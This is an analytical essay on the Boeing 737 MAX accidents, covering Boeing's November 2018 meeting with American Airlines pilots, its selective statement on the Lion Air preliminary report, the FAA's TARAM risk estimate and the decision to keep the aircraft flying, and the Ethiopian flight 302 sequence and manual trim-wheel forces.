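On 27 November, three Boeing representatives visited the Allied Pilots Association, the union of American Airlines' 15,000 pilots, at its headquarters in Fort Worth, Texas. *Boeing ‘resisted pilot’s calls for action’ on 737 Max planes* (Gelles and Kitroeff, 2019) identifies them as Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice president, Craig Bomben, a senior test pilot, and John Moloney, a lobbyist. American had 24 MAX aircraft in service at the time of the Lion Air crash. A recording of the meeting reached the press the following May.

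The pilots complained first about the missing information. Michaelis told the visitors that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane", and that nobody else did either. Another pilot said, in a passage that CBS News broadcast, that crews were "the last line of defense" and needed the knowledge. One of the Boeing officials agreed that pilots deserved to know what was on their aircraft. But he doubted that understanding the system would have changed the outcome, and he suggested that a pilot might fly a million miles and see such a failure perhaps once, according to CNN's *Audio reveals pilots angrily confronting Boeing about 737 Max feature* (2019). He presumably meant that any one pilot was unlikely ever to see it. Taken literally, his figure would make the failure common, since an airliner flying 3,000 miles a day covers a million miles in less than a year.

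The official's doubt has some basis, since the crew of 28 October stopped MCAS without knowing the system existed. But KNKT thought that knowing about MCAS would have helped the next crew.

The pilots had also heard that MCAS could fail because of a single faulty part. Sinnett, a Boeing official, denied this, saying that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". On this view, the system would still be safe if the sensor failed, because the pilot would recognise the unwanted trim and switch it off. Sinnett added that, "rightly or wrongly", Boeing had designed the aircraft and the FAA had certified it on that basis. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, took a similar position a year later. The House committee's staff asked him whether the reliance on one sensor, the inactive alert and the changes that Boeing had made to MCAS during flight testing without fully reassessing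 its safety had concerned him after the Lion Air crash. He said no, because the philosophy of the flight deck was based on pilot intervention.

Relying on pilots to handle some failures is normal in aviation, and every emergency checklist depends on it. But Boeing was relying on them as the backup for a function it had chosen not to tell them about. Engineers test whether a mechanical backup meets a required standard. The equivalent for a pilot would have been training on the failure, ideally in a simulator with the stick shaker running. Sinnett told the union that the assumption was "that the flight crews have been trained", meaning trained for a runaway stabilizer in general.

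Michaelis wanted Boeing to ask the FAA for a second emergency directive requiring a software update. The directive would probably have taken the MAX out of service until the update was ready. Sinnett refused because nobody had yet concluded that MCAS was the "sole cause" of the accident. He also did not want to rush flight-critical software and "do a crappy job of fixing the right things", or fix the wrong things.

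The first reason was a sensible argument against rushing the software, but it does not show that the aircraft had to keep flying while engineers worked on it. The second required MCAS to be the only cause of the crash, and hardly any accident has only one cause. KNKT eventually named nine contributing factors, and the other eight would not have been a reason to leave MCAS unchanged.

Sinnett was more open about the design than these replies suggest. He told the pilots that Boeing was asking whether its assumptions had been valid, and the visitors described changes under consideration, including one that would let MCAS activate only once. A Boeing official estimated that the work would take "maybe six weeks-ish". It took far longer, but in November the estimate made relying on the checklist look like a short-term measure. Sinnett answered "Absolutely" when the union's spokesman, Dennis Tajer,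 asked whether the situation was under control before any software fix.

The union did not publicise the argument. Tajer told USA Today that the meeting had been "productive" and that Boeing had listened. Intelligent Aerospace's *Air Lion aftermath* (2018) reprinted his remarks two days later. At the meeting, the union's president had thanked the visitors for being candid. The House committee notes that the visitors left out critical details about MCAS, and that it is unclear whether they knew them.

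### Boeing's statement on the preliminary report

KNKT published its preliminary report in Jakarta on 28 November, when it was still the 27th in the United States. Boeing responded the same day with a ten-paragraph statement, most of which repeated facts from KNKT's report.

Boeing offers condolences in the first paragraph. In the second, it assures passengers, without giving evidence, that no aircraft in history has been safer than the MAX. In the next two, it describes its cooperation with the investigation and introduces the report.

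Boeing's account of the accident begins with maintenance. The fifth paragraph covers the airspeed and altitude problems in the logs, the repairs that did not fix them, and the replacement of an AOA sensor. The sixth describes how the engineer told the captain of the 28 October flight about the replacement sensor. Boeing points out that KNKT's report has no records of the sensor's installation or calibration and does not indicate whether the part was new or refurbished.

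Boeing describes that captain's response in the seventh and eighth paragraphs. The crew turned off the electric trim "within minutes". Boeing calls the runaway stabilizer checklist a memory item and says its own bulletin and the FAA's directive had reaffirmed it as the right response to unintended stabilizer movement "regardless of source". Boeing describes the rest of the flight as uneventful, then notes that KNKT does not state that the captain told maintenance he had used the checklist.

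Boeing describes Flight 610 itself in one paragraph, the ninth. It says the aircraft experienced automatic nose-down trim and the crew repeatedly trimmed up, keeping control for about ten minutes. Boeing ends the account by noting that, "unlike" with the previous flight, KNKT's report does not state whether the pilots carried out the runaway stabilizer procedure or used the cutout switches. In the last paragraph, Boeing refers all questions to the Indonesian investigators.

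Very little of this is inaccurate. The most doubtful word is "uneventful", because the captain's stick shaker never stopped. Several of Boeing's hints also turned out to be justified. The replacement sensor was a repaired unit with a calibration error, the log entry was badly incomplete, and the crew of flight 610 never used the cutout switches.

The slant comes from which gaps in KNKT's report Boeing chose to mention. It lists four: the sensor's installation and calibration records, whether the sensor was new, the captain's report to maintenance, and the last crew's use of the procedure. All four concern mechanics or pilots. Boeing could have added, just as accurately, that the report did not explain why one reading could move the stabilizer, or whether the pilots had ever heard of the function that moved it. Boeing could have answered both questions itself.

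The order of information also matters, because readers learn about a troublesome part, a poorly documented repair and a crew who solved the problem with a standard checklist before they reach flight 610. They are then likely to ask why the second crew did not do the same.

Boeing's public statement attributes the wrong airspeeds and altitudes on flight 610 to "erroneous AOA data". In the next sentence, Boeing writes that the aircraft "experienced automatic nose down trim" but gives no cause. Three weeks earlier, Boeing had told airlines in the title of a bulletin that erroneous AOA data caused such movement. The public statement omits this link between the bad sensor and the dive. It also omits MCAS, the fact that pilots had not known about it, the stick shaker, and the software change that Boeing officials were discussing in Fort Worth on the same day.

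### What Boeing's safety board had already decided

In September 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022), which polices what companies tell investors, found that in this statement Boeing had selectively highlighted facts that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance. Boeing had not disclosed that an internal safety review had found that MCAS posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue", or that it had already begun a redesign.

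According to a summary of the SEC's order on Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog, Boeing's Safety Review Board met in November 2018 to consider how much work repeated unintended MCAS activation created for a crew and how little time the crew might have to recover the aircraft. It concluded that together these were a safety issue that Boeing had to fix. In mid-November, engineers decided that MCAS needed a redesign but that the fleet could keep flying in the meantime. The FAA reached similar conclusions but wanted the redesign sooner.

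Boeing's staff had raised part of this concern in June 2016, when an engineer asked a colleague whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated MCAS activation was a safety matter. The colleague thought not, "other then the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim, according to an email that the House committee obtained. There is no sign that the board saw this exchange in 2018.

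The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and other senior executives learned of the board's conclusions in mid-November, as the communications staff began drafting a press release. Some early drafts mentioned that Boeing was working with the FAA to speed up a software update for MCAS. By 20 November Boeing's share price had fallen more than 11 per cent, and Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was "playing defense" too much. After reading a draft of the preliminary report, he told staff to add some of its facts to the release and suggested removing the mention of the planned redesign. The final version did not mention MCAS. Boeing's shares rose 4.8 per cent after it was published. Boeing had shown drafts to the FAA and the NTSB, but a senior NTSB official complained after publication that the release was "not appropriate" and led readers to Boeing's own analytical conclusion.

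Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle the case "without admitting or denying" the SEC's findings. The case also covered remarks from April 2019. The SEC based its account on Boeing's internal documents, but no court tested it. The SEC's head of enforcement accused Boeing of putting "profits over people", though the legal finding was narrower. The order's opening, quoted in a database kept by NYU Law, refers to a "failure to exercise reasonable care", which is negligence and did not require the SEC to show that anyone had intended to deceive. The SEC sought to protect investors, not passengers or pilots.

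By the end of November, the public knew that a problem existed. The FAA had declared an unsafe condition on 7 November, newspapers had named MCAS, and by 30 November Fortune had relayed a Reuters report of a software update. But outsiders did not know that Boeing's own safety board had doubts about how well crews could cope. The board believed the aircraft needed fixing because crews would have a heavy workload and too little time. Boeing's public statement presented the checklist as the appropriate response and pointed to a crew who had used it successfully.

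By mid-November, Boeing had correctly identified the mechanism in its technical documents and its safety board. Its engineers then judged that the problem was not urgent enough to ground the fleet while they repaired it. Boeing's public statement, however, gave a misleading impression of the cause itself, which the company's own experts had already got largely right.

### The case for saying little

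Boeing and the FAA had reasons for caution. Under international rules, the country leading an investigation controls the release of all information about it, according to a document from the Senate Commerce Committee. A manufacturer that comments freely can prejudice the inquiry or damage its own standing in it. Divers also had not yet found the cockpit voice recorder, and nobody had shown why the replacement sensor gave wrong readings. Boeing and the FAA might have had to withdraw a confident early explanation, and learning a wrong explanation can leave a pilot worse off than having only a checklist.

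These reasons would justify a short public statement like the one about the bulletin, at least on the causes of the crash. They do not explain why pilots had to wait for a description of MCAS, because how a certified aircraft works is not evidence that belongs to an accident inquiry. Boeing was able to describe the system to airlines in its message of 10 November without mentioning flight 610.

In its statement of 27 November, Boeing spent five paragraphs on what KNKT had and had not reported, and only then referred questions to the investigators. A statement with only condolences, a link to KNKT's report and the same closing line would have respected the inquiry better. Boeing also removed a sentence about the software update from the draft. That sentence concerned the company's own engineering work, which its officials told the pilots in Fort Worth about the same day.

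## The risk estimate and the decision to keep the aircraft flying

By mid-November 2018, engineers at Boeing and the FAA agreed that MCAS needed a redesign and that airlines could keep flying the MAX until the redesign was ready. On 3 December the FAA estimated that, if the software was not repaired, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It then left the aircraft in service. Converting the lifetime figure into one for the few months that the repair was supposed to take makes the decision easier to understand, though not necessarily to defend.

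### How TARAM works

The FAA made its estimate with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which predicts future accidents from a known defect. After the two crashes, Congress ordered a review of the method. A committee of engineers, statisticians and former airline and industry staff wrote the review, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

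When a safety problem appears in service, FAA engineers first judge it quickly and without numbers. If it seems urgent, the agency issues an emergency directive and does the full analysis later. After the Lion Air crash, it issued the directive on 7 November, and the risk estimate followed almost four weeks later.

For the full analysis, engineers trace the chain of events that leads from the defect to a fatal accident, then multiply three quantities:

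Fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × probability that an occurrence ends in an accident × severity

An occurrence here is an AOA sensor that fails and reads too high. Engineers find the expected number of occurrences by multiplying the failure rate by the exposure, which depends on the number of aircraft, how much they fly and for how many years. The probability in the middle of the formula is the chance that a failed sensor leads to a crash, which for the original MCAS depended mostly on whether the crew regained control. Severity is either the share of the people on board who would die or the number of deaths.

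The main result is the total uncorrected fleet risk, the number of fatal accidents to expect over the remaining life of the fleet if nobody corrects the defect. Engineers also calculate an individual risk, the chance of death per hour of flight, because a defect in only a few aircraft can make them very dangerous even when the fleet total is low. FAA managers use both figures to decide whether to require a repair.

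If a repair is required, the engineers calculate two more fleet risks, for the next 90 days and for the "control program", the period in which the repair takes place. These help managers judge how urgent the repair is and whether the plan for it is acceptable. The FAA's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, meant to replace the 2011 edition that was in force in 2018, also includes the number of days until the risk during the repair period reaches the agency's guideline. The FAA released the draft for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

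TARAM has no threshold at which the FAA must ground an aircraft. Only the agency's administrator can make that decision, and the National Academies agree that engineers should not have a fixed threshold for it. They add that the administrator and senior staff therefore need to see and understand the results.

### The estimate of 3 December 2018

The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee learned of this assumption from an FAA briefing a year later. FlightGlobal describes the 1 per cent as the share of crews who would not successfully follow the emergency directive. The FAA also assumed that the MAX fleet would eventually grow to 4,800 aircraft.

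On these assumptions, the FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in about 30 years, or roughly one crash every two years. The FAA had already allowed for the directive in this estimate, assuming that pilots had the new manual text but that Boeing never repaired MCAS. It also assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board, and five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

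On 11 December, staff presented the estimate to the FAA Seattle certification office's Corrective Action Review Board, which considers what to do about defects in service. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later printed the presentation form in its hearing record, *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Accounts of the estimate differ on the expected lifetime. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45 years, not 30, and gives the total as 15.4.

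Peter DeFazio, the Oregon Democrat who chaired the committee, made the estimate public at that hearing, on 11 December 2019. He asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft as soon as it had the result. According to Marco News, he said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. If so, the MAX estimate was higher than any of those, but the FAA was used to forecasts of several crashes for defects it then had manufacturers repair.

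DeFazio also compared the result with "10 to the minus 9", the certification standard under which a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If each MAX flew 3,000 hours a year, the FAA's estimate equals one crash in about 29 million hours, or about 35 times the rate the standard allows. Under the draft handbook, engineers are not supposed to use TARAM to validate or invalidate an earlier certification, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But a gap that large was a strong reason to require a repair, which the FAA intended to do.

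### The chance of a second crash before the repair

In his question, DeFazio treated a lifetime forecast as a reason for immediate action. To decide whether the MAX could keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, the FAA needed to know the risk over those months. The arithmetic below is the author's simplification, not the FAA's calculation.

A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so fifteen crashes would be one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Between the Lion Air crash and the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the MAX fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387. An average of roughly 310 aircraft over those 132 days is about 112 aircraft-years. Dividing 112 by 9,600 gives 0.012 expected crashes, or about a 1 per cent chance of a crash.

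The chance changes little if the FAA meant a 45-year lifetime. It would be higher if the FAA assumed that the fleet would grow gradually to 4,800 aircraft, because the same 15 crashes would then be spread over fewer aircraft-years. Halving the aircraft-years would double the chance to a little over 2 per cent.

The assumption about pilots matters much more. The expected number of crashes in the table rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail. The last column assumes that crashes happen independently of one another.

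| Assumption | Expected crashes in 132 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 crew in 100 fails, 45-year lifetime | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 1 crew in 100 fails, 30-year lifetime | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 1 crew in 10 fails, 30-year lifetime | 0.12 | 11% |
| 1 crew in 2 fails, 30-year lifetime | 0.58 | 44% |

The FAA could not know in December that the second crash would come in March, so the more relevant period for its decision runs from the estimate to the planned repair. According to the House committee, which cites the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019, up to 240 days after the estimate. With deliveries continuing, the fleet would have averaged perhaps 400 aircraft over that period. Using the FAA's own inputs, the chance of another crash before the repair was about 3 per cent. If half of all crews failed, the expected number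 of crashes would be about 1.4.

These figures show how the FAA could believe both that the defect was intolerable and that the repair could wait. Fifteen crashes in 30 years would have been a disaster for the aircraft and for the agency. A 3 per cent chance of a crash over eight months may have looked like a risk that regulators sometimes accept while a manufacturer prepares a repair, although that crash could kill nearly 200 people. The estimate of 15 crashes is therefore not enough to show that the decision was unreasonable on the FAA's figures. The stronger criticism is that the short-term risk looked small only because the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

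### One crew in a hundred

It is unclear how the FAA arrived at that assumption. The agency gave the National Academies a copy of the MAX analysis but declined to discuss it, so the Academies' committee could not comment on it.

According to the National Academies, when an analysis needs a figure for pilots' reliability, the Seattle office has usually relied on the subjective judgement of flight test pilots, and on simulator data if necessary. Test pilots know the aircraft's systems better than typical airline pilots do, and they usually know that a failure is coming. Even so, one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly to unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator years earlier. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

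Nuclear regulators and NASA use a more systematic approach called human reliability analysis. Analysts typically break a response into small tasks and give each one a basic error rate, often from simulator data. They adjust the rates for conditions such as stress, fatigue and training, and use the adjusted rates to calculate the probability that the whole response fails. The National Academies found no mechanism in TARAM for assessing crews in this way and recommended that the FAA start collecting the data needed to do so.

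An analysis of that kind would have suited the MCAS problem. Pilots who reliably handle a runaway stabilizer on its own might do much worse when it comes with four or five warnings, so the FAA needed to know how often they would fail in that situation.

By December 2018, two MAX crews were known to have faced the failure, and one of them had lost control. DeFazio described this to Stephen Dickson, the FAA administrator, as a 50 per cent success rate, which fell to 33 per cent after the Ethiopian crash.

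Two flights are far too few to establish a rate. They are also a biased sample, because the crash led people to look for the earlier flight. Both took place before the directive, which should have helped later crews, so an analyst could reasonably have expected crews to fail less often. But the FAA assumed that new text in a manual would make such failures about fifty times rarer than in the only two known cases, and it needed evidence for so large an improvement.

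More evidence was available from that month's simulator sessions at Boeing, where even participants who knew what was coming struggled with the checklist. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that, in written answers after the 2019 hearing, the FAA conceded that the crew response times assumed in certifying the MAX "failed to take into account the full range of pilot experience" around the world. The FAA was describing Boeing's design work, not the December estimate, but the same weakness probably affected both.

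### How often sensors would fail

The FAA seems to have been much more pessimistic about sensors than about pilots. If crews mishandled one sensor failure in 100, and each mishandled failure caused a crash, the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes implies about 1,500 sensor failures over the life of the fleet, or one for every 96 aircraft-years. At that rate, the fleet would have had slightly more than one such failure in the 132 days between the crashes. The only known failure in that period was on flight 302. By this rough calculation, the FAA's implied forecast of sensor failures was about right for the period, but its forecast of the crew's response was wrong.

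Boeing's record of 25 stick-shaker activations in more than 240 million flight hours implies a much lower failure rate. At 3,000 hours per aircraft per year, that is one activation per 3,200 aircraft-years. At this rate, 4,800 aircraft would have about 45 failures over 30 years, and less than half a crash if one crew in 100 fails to cope. The FAA therefore cannot have based its estimate on that record alone. It presumably gave heavy weight to the Lion Air failure, which had occurred after only seventeen months of MAX service.

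The best defence of the decision to keep the aircraft flying is the historical rate of sensor failure. At that rate, the chance of a second crash in the 132 days would have been about 2 per cent even if half of all crews lost control after a failure, which would make the Ethiopian crash very bad luck. However, the FAA did not make this argument with its own figures, and a new aircraft with new equipment may not have the same failure rate as older models.

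A rate estimated from one event is also very uncertain. The National Academies illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which engineers observe one failure in 100,000 flight hours and know nothing else. Their best single estimate is one in 100,000, but the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of lying between about one in 930,000 and one in 21,000, and a 26 per cent chance of being at least twice the estimate.

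The single figure of 15.4 crashes does not show how uncertain the inputs were. The National Academies found that FAA guidance for decisions about aircraft in service considered only single-value estimates. Engineers sometimes tested the effect of changing one input, but they did not work out how uncertainty in several inputs combined. For the MAX, changing just the assumed share of crews who would fail, from one in 100 to half, would have raised the estimate for the period before the repair from a 3 per cent risk of a crash to more than one expected crash.

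### Who saw the estimate

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the MAX analysis. But he believed his staff had "used the process the right way". The FAA confirmed that the senior staff who prepared the estimate had answered the committee's questions, but it would not say who else had known of the estimate at the time and did not hand over internal messages about it.

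It is not publicly known whether the estimate reached Daniel Elwell, then the acting administrator and the only person who could have grounded the aircraft based on it. DeFazio suspected that managers in Seattle who were too close to Boeing had made most of the decisions without telling Washington. Dickson answered that managers are also experts, and that technical staff and managers sometimes disagree. DeFazio's suspicion fits Bahrami's account, but the FAA's silence doesn't prove it. The people who handled the estimate may simply have considered it routine because a repair was already under way.

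Reviewers outside the FAA might have caught the assumption about pilots. The National Academies found that by 2022 the FAA had only one recognised expert on TARAM, and recommended that the agency study independent peer review for major cases. The public could not question the estimate either, because people learned of it only at the December 2019 hearing, more than a year after the FAA made it.

Dickson defended the decision to leave the aircraft in service. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed the emergency directive was sufficient. Dickson also told the committee that in December 2018 "we really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was. This is hard to reconcile with his later written answers, in which he accepted that the FAA had known how the faulty sensor set off MCAS.

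The two statements conflict less if "root cause" meant the whole explanation, including why the sensor misread and why the crew did not recover. Those questions were unanswered in December, but the FAA did not need the answers to judge the danger to other aircraft, and it had made its estimate without them.

### The checklist as an interim measure

Bahrami told the committee's staff in an interview that the fundamental issue was the redesign of MCAS, which had begun immediately after the first accident, and that the directive was meant to limit the risk in the meantime. He answered "Yes, we did" when the staff suggested that the FAA had decided the changes could wait.

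Interim measures are common in aviation because regulators would otherwise have to ground aircraft constantly while defects were repaired. The National Academies observe that only an aircraft out of service is absolutely safe. Whether an interim measure is acceptable depends on how well it works and how long it has to last. The FAA was too optimistic about how well its measure would work, and the expected date of the repair kept moving.

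In late November a Boeing official had told the American Airlines pilots' union that the work might take about six weeks. The FAA was expecting a repair by July 2019, more than seven months after that meeting. When Dickson testified in December 2019, the certification flight test had not yet taken place. By then the planned changes included a comparison of the two AOA sensors, a limit on how much nose-down trim the automatic system could command, and cross-checks between the flight control computers. Regulators examined the software much more closely after the second crash, so this later delay does not prove that July was unrealistic. But July was already months later than the Boeing official's estimate, and each additional month meant relying on pilots for longer.

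Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the crashes, according to the House committee, including the one that crashed as flight 302. If Boeing had stopped deliveries on the day of the Lion Air crash, the fleet would have accumulated about a quarter fewer aircraft-years between then and 10 March. A pause would have reduced the risk without taking any aircraft away from an airline, but it would have been costly for Boeing, which receives much of an aircraft's price on delivery.

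Besides relying on the manual text or grounding the fleet, the FAA could have required every MAX crew to practise the failure in a simulator, with the stick shaker running and the airspeed readings disagreeing. Simulators were scarce and the training would have taken months, but it would have strengthened the protection on which the whole plan depended. It would also have shown how ordinary crews responded.

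Boeing proposed that pilots train for the revised software only by reading, without a computer course or a simulator session. That might have been enough for an aircraft in which one bad sensor could no longer trigger MCAS, but it did not help the crews who were still flying with the old software.

### Two reviews that found no violation

While Boeing worked on the repair, it and the FAA also examined how MCAS had come to be certified. On 17 December 2018 Boeing gave FAA officials a presentation on the subject, which the House committee summarises. It was fairly frank about the gaps in Boeing's work:

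- Engineers had identified the possibility of false data from a single AOA sensor but had left it out of one of their main failure analyses, on the basis of "engineering judgment".
- They had finished that analysis before Boeing changed MCAS during flight testing, and did not repeat it afterwards.
- They had considered repeated unwanted activation no worse than a single one.
- They had not tried out in a simulator the loss of one sensor followed by false data from the other, because they considered the combination extremely improbable.
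- One hazard table still described the preliminary limits on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

Boeing concluded that none of this had broken a rule or departed from the approved process, and each decision may have been permissible by itself. But the Lion Air crash had involved both false data from a single sensor and repeated activation, so the gaps in the old analysis were a reason to doubt its conclusion that pilots would cope.

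The FAA office that oversees Boeing carried out its own review. Its draft, dated 8 February 2019, also found no failure by Boeing to comply with the regulations. The FAA had not finished the review when the second aircraft crashed a month later.

Compliance was worth reviewing because it affects whether the FAA can penalise a manufacturer and whether the rules need to change. But it is a poor guide to whether an aircraft can safely keep flying. The FAA had already declared an unsafe condition in an aircraft it considered compliant. A finding of no violation could reassure officials about the past without giving them any new information about the next sensor failure. The House committee concluded more broadly that rules such an aircraft could satisfy needed reform.

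### What Congress and Boeing's directors heard

On 14 February 2019 Bahrami briefed DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee. According to the House committee, he and his colleagues called the Lion Air accident a "one-off" and spent their time blaming the pilots. This account comes from the people he briefed and was written down after the second crash had made the remark look terrible. DeFazio also repeated the account at the hearing, with Dickson present.

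If the account is accurate, Bahrami's description contradicted both the November directive, which treated the hazard as a problem with the aircraft type, and the December forecast. He may have spoken in good faith, since he said he did not know the details of the estimate. But members of Congress who heard "one-off" had little reason to ask how long the repair would take, or what would happen if another sensor failed before then.

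Boeing's directors appear to have heard something similar from the company's management. The main source is a September 2021 opinion of the Delaware Court of Chancery in a shareholder suit over the board's oversight of safety. The judge had to decide only whether the suit could proceed, so she accepted the shareholders' factual allegations as true. Many of them came from Boeing's board records, but they were never tested at trial.

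On those facts, no committee of the board was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. After the Lion Air crash, Muilenburg, the chief executive, assured the directors that the MAX was safe. The board held its first call about the crash in late November, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors considered an internal investigation but put it off while the official inquiries continued.

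Directors are not engineers, and it was sensible to avoid interfering with an accident investigation. But they could still have asked management, without waiting for KNKT, what Boeing's internal safety review had concluded, why the software needed to change, and what evidence showed that pilots would cope until it was changed.

### Wrong cause or wrong urgency

The evidence mainly suggests that FAA staff misjudged how urgent the problem was. They forecast crashes across a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, which they would have had no reason to do if they believed the crash was purely the fault of a Lion Air crew or mechanic.

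The "one-off" briefing is evidence of misattribution because, like Boeing's public statement in November, it gave outsiders a less accurate account than engineers in the same organisation already had. This probably had practical consequences, since airlines, foreign regulators and members of Congress might have pressed for a faster repair or for simulator training if they had known about the FAA's forecast.

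Both errors also involved the belief that pilots could be expected to handle an MCAS malfunction. Someone who thinks that the crew of flight 610 failed at a routine task will tend to regard the crash as exceptional and to accept that 99 crews in 100 would do better. There is no sign that FAA staff derived their figure from a low opinion of the Lion Air pilots, and the certification of MCAS had depended on the same belief before either crash. But because of this belief, people who understood the mechanism correctly could still treat a second crash as unlikely.

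Correcting the public account would not have been enough to fix the risk estimate. The FAA also needed to find out how often ordinary crews recovered from this failure. It could have started by testing a few dozen airline pilots in a simulator without telling them beforehand what would go wrong.

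## How the second crash changed the explanation

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 was the first known test of the pilot instructions that Boeing and the FAA had relied on since November 2018. The airline had put the FAA's new text into its flight manual on 11 November and had also added Boeing's bulletin, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). The crew recognised the unwanted trim and used the cutout switches, but still lost control of the aircraft.

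### The flight of 10 March 2019

The captain, who was flying, was 29 and had 8,122 flight hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. Times below are in universal time.

At 05:38:44, just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed and altitude displays began to read too low. The heater in the left vane failed at about the same time. The *ET 302 AIB Interim Investigation Report* (2020), from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia, said the timing was consistent with a single event causing both the sensor and heater failures. The bureau later disagreed with its American and French counterparts about what that event was.

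The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, at 05:39:23, but it was using the false data and soon lowered the nose to gain speed. The first officer raised the flaps on the captain's order. At 05:39:56 the autopilot disconnected by itself, and MCAS could activate once the flaps finished retracting.

MCAS ran for nine seconds from 05:40:00 and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain pulled with about 90 pounds of force and trimmed nose-up for two seconds. Five seconds after he released the trim switch, MCAS started again and took the stabilizer to 0.4 units before he interrupted it. He then trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, which brought it back to 2.3. The first officer twice suggested the cutout switches and the captain agreed. The first officer most likely moved them at 05:40:38. When the computer commanded a third nose-down movement five seconds later, the stabilizer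 did not move.

For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots held the nose up by pulling on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. The engines stayed near take-off thrust because the false data kept the automatic throttle from getting valid commands and the crew did not reduce the thrust manually. At 05:41:21 the aircraft exceeded its speed limit of 340 knots, which set off another continuous warning.

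At 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it by hand. He stopped pulling on the column, tried the trim wheel for about five seconds, and reported that it was not working either. The captain asked him to keep pulling, and soon afterwards they requested a return to the airport.

At 05:43:04 the captain said that the pitch was "not enough". A few seconds later the crew restored power to the electric trim. They pressed the trim switch twice, very briefly, and tried to engage the autopilot again. At 05:43:21 MCAS ran for five seconds and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0. The nose dropped to 40 degrees below the horizon and the speed reached 500 knots. The recordings ended 23 seconds after that last activation began. FlightGlobal noted that investigators did not specify in the interim report why the crew had restored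 the power.

### Why the hand wheel would not turn

The wheel in the cockpit pulls cables that turn a long screw at the tail, and the screw raises or lowers the front edge of the stabilizer. Whoever turns the wheel therefore works against the force of the air on the stabilizer.

Two things made that force unusually large on flight 302. The stabilizer was pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to pull on the column, which raised the elevators at the stabilizer's rear edge. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains that the air pressing on the raised elevators put an extra load on the stabilizer, and therefore on the screw. The aircraft was also flying very fast. Air loads grow roughly with the square of the speed, so they are about 2.4 times as large at 340 knots as at 220.

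Relaxing the column would have made the wheel easier to turn, but it would also have let the nose drop when the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet above the airport. Even if the wheel had moved, the first officer would have needed about 40 turns to put the aircraft back in trim, because the stabilizer was about 2.5 units out and each unit takes 15 turns.

In July 2019, investigators tested the manual trim wheel in a MAX training simulator in Addis Ababa. With the stabilizer at 2.5 units, two pilots pushing together could not complete one turn at 220 knots, and at 250 and 300 knots they could not move the wheel at all. That December, a team that included the NTSB, the FAA and Boeing used a test rig in Seattle to measure the forces.

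| Condition | Force on the wheel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 lb | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 lb | Manageable with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 lb | Jerky; 15 turns would be tiring |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30–40 lb | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |
| 340 knots, 2.5 units out of trim (flight 302) | 42–53 lb, calculated by Boeing | Beyond the range of the rig |

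Some participants were surprised at how hard the wheel was to turn. At 340 knots it was harder to turn on the rig than in the training simulator, so a pilot who had practised in the simulator might have expected it to turn more easily.

### What the reminder left out

Boeing and the FAA had stressed cutting electric power to the stabilizer more than any other step. The Ethiopian crew did so 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer, following two activations, but still crashed. The Lion Air crew of 28 October, who landed and whom Boeing had held up as an example, had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to do it, after 12 activations.

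The cutout switches only stop the stabilizer where it is, and the crew must then trim it by hand. In its November directive, the FAA had told pilots they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before cutting the power. It did not warn them that they might be unable to turn the trim wheel by hand if they left this step unfinished.

Fully retrimming the aircraft was hard because MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the captain's switch did. With the flaps up, MCAS moved it at 0.27 units a second, while the captain's nine-second input moved it back by 1.9 units, or about 0.21 a second. He would have needed to hold the switch for roughly 12 more seconds to reach a trimmed condition. At that moment, the first officer was suggesting the cutout switches, and the ground-proximity system had just warned them not to sink.

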